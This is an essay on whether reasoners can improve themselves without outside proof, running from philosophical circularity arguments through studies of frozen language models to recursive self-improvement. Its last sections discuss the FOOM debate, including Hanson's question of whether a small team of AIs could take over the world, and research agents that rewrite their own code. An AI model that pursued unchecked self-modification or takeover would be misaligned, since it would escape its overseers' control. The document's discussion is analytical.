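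Bad methods can pass the same kind of test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes Alston's later admission that crystal-ball gazing, if reliable, could also be shown to be reliable by its own track record. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, compared using reason to defend reason with asking a man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar will both say yes. According to *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016), Alston remained divided about how much such arguments achieve.

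The philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a driver called Roxanne, who doesn't know how accurate her fuel gauge is. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She does this many times and counts the gauge as right every time. Because she compared the gauge only with itself, it would have got a perfect score even if it had been stuck. In the earlier formula for checking, a and b are both 1, so the result should not change her opinion of the gauge.

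Some self-checks are more informative than Roxanne's. Suppose her gauge is equally likely to be accurate, to be wrong by a constant amount or to give random readings. If she reads it several times in a row and gets the same answer, she can practically rule out random readings, and the chance that the gauge is accurate rises from a third to a half. More readings won't raise it further, because a constant error produces equally consistent readings. The philosopher Alvin Goldman similarly argued that if our eyes misled us at random, we would notice many contradictions.

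A rule that nobody can learn from a source before knowing it is reliable would forbid all such arguments, but it would also make learning impossible. To find out whether a source is reliable, we would have to check some of its results using that source or another, and we would first have to know that the source we used was reliable. Sceptics in ancient Greece posed this puzzle, now called the problem of the criterion. Most philosophers would rather accept that knowledge is suspiciously easy to acquire than conclude that it is impossible.

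### A reasoner who trusts anti-induction

In his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky imagines minds that expect something less the more often it has happened. When someone asks why they keep using a method that never seems to work, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

The joke is a serious problem for anyone who defends a method by its record. People who reason by induction, the usual way of learning from experience, expect their method to keep working because it has worked so far, while anti-inductive reasoners expect theirs to start working because it has failed so far. Both can defend their method if they are allowed to use it in the defense.

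| Record so far | An inductive reasoner's view of induction | An anti-inductive reasoner's view of anti-induction |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly successes | It will probably keep working, so keep it | It will probably start to fail, so drop it |
| Mostly failures | It will probably keep failing, so drop it | It will probably start to work, so keep it |

The two cases differ somewhat, because an inductive reasoner would lose confidence in induction if it kept failing, while an anti-inductive reasoner becomes more confident in anti-induction with every failure. Induction's good record therefore means that it has passed a test it could have failed. This difference is an excellent reason for us to prefer induction, but it will not persuade anti-inductive reasoners, because they do not accept past success as evidence that a method will keep working.

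We can use such a reasoner to test the alternatives to proof that philosophers have proposed. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher, compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea because they can never put into dry dock. They can replace any plank as long as they stand on others. The American pragmatists C. S. Peirce and John Dewey had a similar idea, which Alston calls contextualism. Any inquiry takes some beliefs for granted, and a later inquiry can question those while taking others for granted.

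Nelson Goodman described in 1955 how a person might repair her own reasoning, and John Rawls later named the result "reflective equilibrium". A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases, and where they conflict she changes whichever she is less willing to keep. For example, she may believe that one case is never enough to generalise from, but also that one burn is enough to learn not to touch a hot stove. She could revise the principle to say that one case can be enough when cases of that kind hardly vary. The revised principle fits the stove, and it also gives her a reason to try a restaurant more than once before giving up on it, since meals there vary.

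Reflective equilibrium can correct a bad habit that is only part of how someone thinks. A gambler who believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely is anti-inductive about coins, but he probably learns from experience about everything else. If he records what follows 1,000 runs of three heads and finds about 500 heads and 500 tails, he has a reason to give up his belief. A completely anti-inductive reasoner has no such conflict to resolve. She judges that the sun will probably not rise tomorrow, as her principle implies. Her judgements and principles may already be in equilibrium, even if all of them are wrong.

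A more practical defence is that we have to use some method and have no better reason to use a different one. Alston once argued that it is reasonable to keep the practices most firmly rooted in our lives, since we could abandon them only with great difficulty, if at all. But an anti-inductive reasoner may find her practices just as hard to abandon. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a sceptic could accept this whole argument, since he denies only that we have reason to think what we see is true, not that it is practical to trust our eyes. In *Circularity and Stability*, Markus Lammenranta argues that appealing to practical rationality does not let us assess our sources of belief without relying on them.

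Yudkowsky does not claim he could convince an anti-inductive reasoner. He writes that there is no argument you can explain to a rock, and that a listener who did not already make basic inferences might be impossible to persuade, much like Carroll's Tortoise. He also admits that Bayes' theorem cannot help on its own. Suppose three of the first nine balls drawn from an urn are red. If every proportion of red was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn started with ten red and ten white balls, and none are put back, the chance is 7/11. Both answers follow from the theorem and differ only in what the person assumed before drawing.

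He recommends examining one's own mind like anything else, by asking how well it works and on what sorts of problem. A person has to do this with the mind she has, but she can examine any of her beliefs, and if she finds a fault she can correct it and look again. He distinguishes this from trusting a sheet of paper on which someone has written a false mass for the helium atom and a claim that everything on the sheet is true. We can explain how natural selection might have produced brains that learn from experience, because animals that didn't learn would have died out, but we have no comparable explanation of how the sheet could have come to be right.

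This explanation uses induction, since biologists learned about natural selection from evidence. It therefore gives an anti-inductive reasoner no reason to change her mind, and Yudkowsky accepts that. But it gives everyone else a reason to think such reasoners are rare. His advice is much more useful to the gambler than to the thoroughly anti-inductive reasoner, who would follow it faithfully and find nothing wrong with her reasoning.

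### Kornblith and Sosa on the value of reflection

According to Ambardekar (2024), the view that we have a duty to examine our beliefs critically goes back to John Stuart Mill, W. K. Clifford and Friedrich Nietzsche. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith challenged this tradition in *On Reflection* (2012). If a belief is suspect until someone has reflected on it, then so are the beliefs that reflection itself produces, such as "I have good reasons for thinking this". If we trust reflection without examining it, we need a reason for not trusting the original belief in the same way.

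Kornblith thinks the psychological evidence is against the claim that reflection is more reliable than unreflective thought. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* quotes his remark that some reflective mechanisms sometimes act as "cognitive yes-men". A person who looks for reasons for something she already believes will usually find some and become more confident, whether or not she is right. According to *Review of Hilary Kornblith's On Reflection*, Kornblith concludes that reflection has no special powers and is the same kind of process as unreflective thought.

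The experiments on bias support much of this. People learned little about their biases from introspection, and telling them to be objective did not help. But considering the opposite did help, and so did averaging two guesses. Kornblith is right that reflection is not reliable just because it is reflection, but some ways of reflecting still improve on the first answer. People can also reflect without introspecting. Someone who reviews her written predictions can examine her own judgement without relying on how it felt at the time.

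Ernest Sosa, whom Kornblith criticises, gives reflection a more important role. He calls a true belief that comes from a reliable process "animal knowledge". "Reflective knowledge" also requires a coherent view of one's sources of belief and why they are reliable. Stewart Cohen and James Van Cleve object that this is still too easy, because someone can gain reflective knowledge by the same circular steps as before. She uses her eyes to collect true beliefs, concludes that her eyes are reliable, and adds this conclusion to her other beliefs, which now fit together better.

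An anti-inductive reasoner could have a perfectly coherent view of her sources. For Kornblith, she is an extreme case of reflection merely endorsing the beliefs a person already has. Sosa can also say that she knows nothing about the future, because reflective knowledge requires animal knowledge and her predictions come from an unreliable process. Both are right about her, but they rely on the unreliability of her predictions, which she cannot discover by her own methods. Lammenranta argues that Sosa's appeal to coherence, like Alston's to practical rationality, fails if we expect it to assess our sources from the outside.

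Sosa's extra requirement is still useful in ordinary cases. The players in Callaway and colleagues' study had learned a reliable routine, but many kept using it where it gave them no advantage. If they had understood that looking at the ends of the paths first worked because the amounts there varied most, they could have checked whether this was true of the new task. Kornblith could reply that this is just one more piece of knowledge about the task. He may be right, but people are unlikely to acquire that knowledge without asking why their method works.

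### Getting better without a proof

In a hypothetical case, two foragers visit the same two bushes every day for a month. One bush has fruit on 90 per cent of days and the other on 10 per cent. After the month, the inductive forager picks the bush where she has found more fruit and eats nine days out of ten, while the anti-inductive forager picks the other and eats one day in ten. Neither can defend her method without using it, but this doesn't affect how much fruit she finds.

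A person's reliability depends on how she reasons and what the world is like, not on whether she can prove that she is reliable. Her reasoning can therefore work well even if her argument for it is circular and fails as a proof. People can also become more reliable without a proof. The players in Callaway and colleagues' study did so by learning from external feedback, as did the volunteers who learned to forecast world events. A sceptic could ask how they knew they had read their scores correctly, but being unable to answer would not make the volunteers' forecasts any worse.

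The anti-inductive forager gets the same feedback, but because she expects her luck to change, each hungry day makes her more confident. She cannot improve by reflecting, however carefully. A population of foragers like her could still improve without anyone changing their mind, because those born with a weaker form of the habit would eat better and have more children.

Proving that a method is reliable does not make it more reliable. In formal systems, Löb's theorem also limits what a system can prove about its own reliability. If Roxanne measures the fuel in her tank with a dipstick and finds that her gauge is accurate, the gauge works no better than before, but she now knows that she can drive past the next petrol station when the gauge reads "half full". Measuring the fuel was worth the trouble if it could have changed her mind about stopping. Doubting all her senses at once could not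 change what she does next, because whatever she concluded, she would have no other way to see the road.

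## Language models whose weights do not change

Even five minutes of training can change people's first answers, so studies of people can never keep the reasoner completely unchanged. Researchers can do so with a large language model, a program that repeatedly calculates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text and adds a token to it. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model. A model is "frozen" if nobody changes its weights while people use it.

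A frozen model's answers can still vary because they depend on its context and scaffold. The context is all the text the model takes in, including its instructions, the question and whatever it has written so far. The scaffold, or harness, is the prompts, memory, tools and control code that people put around the model. A researcher can therefore give the same weights the same questions with and without a method. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the method caused the difference. The weights are a file, so anyone who has it can check that the protected level stayed the same by comparing the file before and after.

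### Why writing out steps helps

Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and someone reads out a long list of swaps, such as "first and fourth", then asks for the final order. A person with paper can write down the new order after each swap, so she only has to deal with one order and one swap at a time.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, using the results of the layer below. If the model has to answer immediately, a list of 10,000 swaps passes through no more layers than a list of ten. Theorists have shown that a transformer answering this way can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Tracking the cups is probably not in TC⁰, though this depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which most experts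 believe but nobody has proved.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same conjecture to show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, unless its width grows impractically fast. (In this arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 on reaching a certain prime, so each number is one token.) The paper then constructs a five-layer transformer of fixed size that can evaluate these expressions by doing one operation at a time and writing out what is left. Each token it writes is fed back through the layers, so if it writes 200 tokens, a chain of dependent calculations can be up to about 1,000 layers long.

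How much a model gains from chain of thought depends on how many tokens it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer writing t tokens can carry out t steps of any Turing machine.

| Tokens written before answering | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably exclude the cups |
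| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known problem where it helps |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

Transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The written text then serves as the tape in Turing's universal machine, or as the clerk's paper, and the weights serve as the fixed table of rules.

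These proofs are about idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the model's numbers become slightly more precise as the text gets longer, so that the model can keep track of positions. To show what a model can do, they also assume a simplified form of attention (how a layer draws on earlier tokens) and a slightly unusual way of rescaling numbers between layers. Their upper limits on what a model can do hold without these last two assumptions.

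The theorems also establish only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that any particular model already has them. To test whether training can find them, Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks. Three-layer models that learned from worked solutions were almost perfect, while models that learned only from answers mostly scored below 60 per cent, even with more layers. But the two groups of models had different weights, so the experiment does not show what written steps do for a frozen model. A frozen model also has to avoid slips, like the person multiplying fifty-digit numbers.

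### Asking a model to review its answer

If writing more helps, a model might also improve by reviewing what it has written. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by asking models to answer questions, criticise their answers and then answer again. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers stopped the process as soon as an answer was right, which they could do only because they knew the right answers.

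| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions per task, but the other models tested also got worse. Earlier studies reported gains from self-correction because they stopped the process as in the last column. Being told when to stop helps a lot, even for someone who is guessing. The common-sense questions had five options each, so a person who guessed at random among the options she hadn't tried, and was told each time whether she was right, would fix half her mistakes in two more attempts. This would raise accuracy from 75.8 per cent to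 87.9, nearly as high as GPT-3.5 reached.

Huang, Chen and colleagues found two more ways in which self-correction could look better than it was. The first was to compare it with a single answer, although it needs several. When three copies of a model debated school mathematics problems, they got 83.0 per cent right, compared with 76.7 for a single response. But the debate used nine responses per question, and a majority vote among nine separate responses got 88.2. The second was to start with poor instructions. In a task that required writing text with a given set of concepts, an earlier study had raised the score from 44 to 67 per cent by having the model revise its work. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 per cent before revising and 75.1 after.

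### When a second look pays

Newer studies have found both gains and losses. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with public weights. Reviewing their answers lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on judging whether one thing causes another.

Zhang explains the mixture with a formula. Suppose a share A of first answers are right, and a review repairs a share R of the wrong ones and spoils a share H of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

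(1 − A)R − AH

The review helps only if A is less than R / (R + H). Two of Meta's Llama models each repaired 35 per cent of their wrong answers, but only the smaller one improved. It spoiled 19 per cent of its right answers to the mathematics problems but still gained 25.5 points, because it had started at only 17.4 per cent. The larger one spoiled 5.4 per cent of its right answers about the passages and lost 1.1 points, because it had started at 89.3 per cent and, at those rates, a review helps only below about 86.5 per cent. At a given repair rate, the more accurate a model is to begin with, the smaller the share of right answers a review can spoil without lowering the score.

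Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, expected reviews to work best where answers are easy to check. One of their tasks was SAT, in which the model has to make a logical formula true by choosing whether each variable is true or false. A small example is

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

One solution is to make x and z true and y false. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the brackets once. The table shows accuracy on this task and on some hard reasoning and knowledge questions, before and after a review.

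| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 78.6% → 92.7% | 97.0% → 100% |
| Reasoning, open-ended | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 80.9% → 82.3% |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0% → 13.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On SAT, Haiku corrected nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers and kept all of its right ones. It also gained slightly on the expert questions, even though the review changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only because just 11 per cent of its original answers were right, so it had few to lose. Haiku seems to have been guessing again more than correcting its mistakes, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

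The difference depends on whether a model is better at judging an answer than at producing one. A wrong SAT solution makes at least one bracket false, and the model can find that bracket by a simple procedure that played no part in the mistake, so b is low in the earlier formula for checking. A model that has a fact wrong can usually check it only against the same faulty knowledge, like the pupil who adds fractions wrongly. Huang, Chen and colleagues likewise concluded that the models of 2023 failed because they could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

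Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the kinds of reasoning question whose answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), though they relied on other language models to rate how easy verification was. They compared reviewed answers only with single answers, so voting among several answers might have done as well with the same amount of computation. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains both with and without outside sources of information, but the gains were steadier with them.

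Zhang trained simple classifiers to predict which answers to review, using information such as how confident the model was in its first answer. For one small model, reviewing every answer about the passages reduced accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, but reviewing only the selected ones raised it to 86.0. For another model, working on questions about causes, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, but reviewing only the selected ones left it at 56.1. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. Deciding when to use a method seems to be difficult for models, as it is for people.

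### Rewriting the instructions

Better instructions can help with every later question of the same kind, whereas a review applies to only one answer. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such instructions by studying failed and successful attempts. The system runs a prompt on a few training tasks, and an evaluator returns a score and comments, such as the error message from a program that failed to run. A model reads the attempts and this feedback, then rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, the system keeps it and tests it on a larger set. The system also keeps developing prompts that are best at only some of the tasks, because they may contain a useful idea that the best overall prompt lacks.

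One of the original prompts was a one-line instruction for a model to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. The final version was over a page long and included instructions to search for whatever the first document left out instead of merely rewording the question. For example, if that document gives the population of a parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

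The new prompts raised aggregate scores by 13 per cent over six tasks, including mathematics and answering questions from several documents. MIPROv2, an earlier automatic method of writing prompts, raised them by 5.6 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues tested the prompts on questions the system had not used to write them. But at least some of the original prompts were very brief, so part of the gain may have come from adding requirements that a careful person would have included from the start, as in the writing task that Huang, Chen and colleagues examined.

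The researchers also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights. On a small model, GEPA scored 6 per cent higher on average and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts at the tasks. This is good evidence that a page of advice can improve a model with fewer attempts than retraining. The evidence that advice can improve a model more than retraining is weaker, because GRPO had 24,000 attempts and researchers often allow far more.

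Other methods build up a collection of notes. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), models repeatedly attempt tasks, reflect on the results and edit their notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) tries to improve this cycle as well as the notes. It reports higher accuracy on the training tasks than the earlier method, with 4.8 times fewer attempts, although accuracy on training tasks is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. Its notes also lost some of their value when a strong model wrote them and a weak one used them, though less than notes from earlier methods did. As with Yudkowsky's chimpanzee, how much advice helps still depends on the reader's ability to use it.

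These methods do not change the weights, but most of them need information from outside the model. GEPA can compare prompts only because people supply tasks with known answers or another way of scoring them. Its prompts are also specialised. Advice about searching for the wider region will not help the model with algebra, just as bat-and-ball training did not help people with unrelated problems.

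### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the same model scored 62.7 per cent in the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in its Provider Adapter harness.

In the Standard harness, the model takes notes and chooses which to carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting, but the table compares the harnesses at the same settings.

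| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort it cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the Standard harness. A model that loses its reasoning between moves has to work things out again, which adds to the cost.

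OpenAI had described this problem two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the record once it became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support this finding.

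These harnesses preserved each model's working, as paper does for a person, but did not teach either model a new strategy for playing games. If a person doing a multiplication lost her page after every line and could keep only a short note, she would do worse, and her score would partly measure how well she wrote notes. ARC Prize tests models this way because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with such notes, and because a common harness allows a fair comparison between companies. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard score does not measure the weights alone. No score can, because every harness has to keep or discard something between moves.

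The underlying model still matters a great deal. Sol reached 38.3 per cent with its reasoning kept and its record condensed, while Astra scored above 96 per cent at every setting. They played different sets of games, but the gap is probably too large for that to be the only cause.

### Did the models already have the ability?

Since the weights never changed, one might say that each method merely drew out an ability the model already had. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) make this idea precise in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and call it "sharpening". A model that learns only from its own output cannot create new information, but it may contain good answers that it rarely produces, and it may be better at recognising them than at generating them.

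Suppose, for example, that a model gives a 60 per cent chance to an answer that begins with A and a 40 per cent chance to one that begins with B. Two equally likely continuations follow A, so each complete answer that begins with A has a 30 per cent chance. Only one continuation follows B, so that answer has a 40 per cent chance. If the model always chooses the most likely next token, it will start with A and miss the most likely complete answer. Finding the most likely answer can be extremely hard when there are many tokens, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

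Huang, Block and colleagues mostly study how to train a model on its own best answers, which changes its weights. But they also tested models with frozen weights. Each model answered every question up to 50 times, and they kept the answer that the model rated as most likely. On every set of questions, at least one model did better this way than by choosing the most likely token at each step. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 answers. In some cases more answers made the results worse, either because the model's ratings poorly predicted which answers were correct or because they favoured short answers that left out the reasoning.

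This kind of selection works only if the model sometimes produces a good answer. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being right, 50 attempts will include a right answer 92 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in 1,000, that falls to 5 per cent. In the experiment, 50 attempts almost always included a right answer, but several of the tests were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where 50 random guesses would usually include one too.

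Sharpening convincingly explains voting and choosing among a model's own answers, but it explains less about the other methods. GEPA brings in information from an evaluator, and the puzzle games provide information after every move, so neither relies only on what was already in the model. Written steps need no outside information, but they can still do more than select among answers the model already produces. The number 4,042 adds no information to "47 × 86", yet someone who cannot multiply in her head does not have the answer until she works it out. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, no transformer can track the five cups through every list of swaps without writing anything down, however many times it tries. With suitable weights, it can do so by writing down the order after each swap. The weights alone are enough to make one swap, so the ability to get through the whole list comes from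 combining them with the written record.

### How people differ from frozen models

A person who uses a method repeatedly can come to follow it automatically, as fluent readers do. A frozen model doesn't get better at following instructions by using them repeatedly. It also retains nothing from notes that are missing from its context, whereas a person who lost their notes would remember some of them. Results with frozen models may therefore understate how much people can gain from practising a method.

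The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because a frozen model already has methods. Its developers trained it on textbooks, worked solutions and arguments, and many models now also learn to reason at length before they answer. As with Hatfield's point about people, the baseline already contains a great deal of culture. If adding the instruction "work step by step" makes no difference to such a model, the model may already be working that way.

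A model's weights also stay frozen only until the next round of training. Huang, Block and colleagues had a small model answer mathematics problems 50 times each, then trained it on the answers it had rated most likely. Its accuracy rose by about 19 per cent relative to its original score, and it no longer needed 50 attempts to get the benefit.

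## Agents that can rewrite their own way of improving

Huang, Block and colleagues changed their small model's weights by training it on its own best answers. But people had designed the training procedure, and it didn't change as the model improved. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could also improve its training procedure would probably either soon stop improving or improve extremely fast.

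### Yudkowsky's growth argument

Yudkowsky's argument in his book with Hanson starts from two long periods. For a few hundred million years, natural selection worked in much the same way and improved brains at what he takes to be a steady or gradually increasing pace. Over the last ten thousand years, human brains stayed about the same while knowledge grew roughly exponentially, because people used what they knew to find out more. In both periods, the improvements did not change what was producing them, just as advances in physics did not give physicists better brains.

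An AI that rewrote its own cognitive algorithms would connect the bottom of Yudkowsky's five levels to the top. He compares this to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, which increases the interest each year, instead of spending it and receiving the same amount every year. Let y be the AI's ability, t the time and m a constant. Without feedback, ability grows at a constant rate, dy/dt = m. If the rate is proportional to the AI's current ability, then dy/dt = my, the equation for compound interest.

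Yudkowsky doesn't think feedback always leads to rapid growth. An optimising compiler translates programs into instructions for a computer and makes them run faster. If it compiles itself, it might run 50 per cent faster from then on. Compiling itself again brings no further gain, because the faster version makes the same optimisations as the slower one. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post in the debate, he likens this to buying a single bond.

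He thinks an AI that improves itself will probably either "flatline", because its improvements lead to too few further improvements, or go "FOOM", because they lead to so many. For an AI to improve itself at anything like the pace of human technology, its returns would have to diminish in exactly the right way.

### Growth between the extremes

Simple equations can test this claim. Suppose that y starts at 1 and m is 0.1.

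| Growth rate, dy/dt | Effect of ability on further improvement | y at t = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| m | None | 6 |
| m√y | Four times the ability doubles the speed | 12.25 |
| my | Twice the ability doubles the speed | About 148 |
| my² | Twice the ability quadruples the speed | Infinite by t = 10 |

With the square root, the solution is y = (1 + mt/2)², which at t = 50 is 3.5², or 12.25. This AI does use its gains to improve itself, so the ability it adds per unit of time rises from 0.1 to 0.35. But its percentage growth per unit of time falls from 10 per cent to under 3 per cent.

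Any growth proportional to y raised to a power between 0 and 1 is of this intermediate kind, not just growth proportional to the square root. For example, y reaches about 8 when the power is 1/4 and about 26 when it is 3/4. This range of cases is much wider than Yudkowsky's argument allows.

Yudkowsky thinks history makes such diminishing returns unlikely. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it seems to have got steady or increasing returns from improving brains. An insightful designer might do worse, but he considers this only a small gap in the argument.

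But history may support Yudkowsky less than he thinks, because the number of researchers grew even though their brains did not change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. With a constant number of researchers, progress would have slowed, as it does in the square-root equation. Yudkowsky mentions the growing population himself, and in a postscript he doubts whether human knowledge has grown exponentially.

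More importantly, we can't learn from either period how hard it is for an AI to find its next improvement. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on that difficulty, which nobody has derived. He described "adding a recursion" as replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), and a commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* replied that it was an open question which AIs would do that.

The last row of the table has a different problem. There, y doubles in 5 units of time, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, and so on, so it becomes infinite by t = 10. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such growth is possible only if the time for each pass through the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If every improvement required a training run of at least a month, ability could still grow faster than exponentially, but it could not become infinite on any particular date.

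### Hanson's replies

Hanson disputed that self-improving AI would be a complete break with the past. He replied that growth through one channel had opened new channels before, so the question is how similar those cases are to an AI that finds more ways to change its design as it gets smarter. Tools, for example, have long helped people make better tools. According to Hanson, bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and at most three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

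Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few important ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why we should expect a small team of AIs to take over the world if a plan like Engelbart's could not.

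Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's results did too little to improve his team's abilities. Better software helped the team work, but they still had to design the next version with the same brains.

Hanson's point about small insights seems weaker for an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself, since the copies could look for small improvements in parallel. His point is more convincing for faults that people discover only by using a tool, because having more copies work on the design does not mean more people use the tool.

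### Scaffolds, weights and successors

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for several different things. The philosopher Toby Ord applies it to an AI that improves its own files, an AI that builds an entirely new system, and cases where people still do almost all the work. How far an experiment bears on Yudkowsky's argument depends on what the AI can change.

When an agent edits its scaffold, the language model that reads the prompts and writes the edits doesn't change, so the agent is more like a person inventing better methods than a person redesigning her brain.

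An agent that changes its weights alters the model itself. Programs that learn Go and chess by playing against themselves do this, and some have become far better than any human player. But people designed the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and it doesn't change as the program improves. Yudkowsky defines a constant brain as one with constant rules of adaptation, so by his definition even these programs have constant brains.

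An AI can also help build its successor, in which case both the model and the method of training it can change. The AI doing the work does not have to improve. A company could use a frozen model to find a more efficient way to train the next one, then use the new model to find an even better way.

### From EURISKO to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Yudkowsky's example of a self-improving program that stalled is Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and some of these were rules for changing other rules. By Yudkowsky's brief account, it modified some of these rules, and the new ones worked noticeably better and made a few more modifications to themselves before the process stalled.

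He gives two explanations: EURISKO was far worse than a human at finding improvements, and each level had only a limited number to find. If EURISKO was just a poor searcher, a better one should keep going for longer, but if it had used up the available improvements, a better one would soon stop too.

Language models have provided much better searchers. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. The newer system tests its changes instead. It starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of versions. In each round, an agent from the archive edits a copy of its own code. The system then tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

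The agent cannot edit the step that proposes what to change. This step uses a prompt, written by the researchers, that gives a language model the agent's code, a record of one of its attempts and the test results, and asks for one general improvement. The model describes the improvement as if for a software engineer, and the agent carries it out.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the earlier system's results on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises. Over 80 rounds, the system's score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on 50 exercises used in training, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, most of which it had not seen. Improving at these exercises can also make the agent better at improving itself, because editing its own code is also a programming task.

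The fixed prompt was tailored to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the benchmark. At least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Such tests could make a self-improving agent discard useful changes, though they do not affect the Polyglot scores.

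### Making the improving step editable

Getting better at reviewing scientific papers does not make an agent better at editing code, so Zhang and colleagues designed "hyperagents", which combine a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The first meta agent has what amounts to a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code, along with tools for running commands and editing files.

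On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 14.0 to 34.0 per cent on the training exercises and from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Making the improving step editable therefore brought no clear advantage in coding, but the editable step did as well as one that people had designed for coding.

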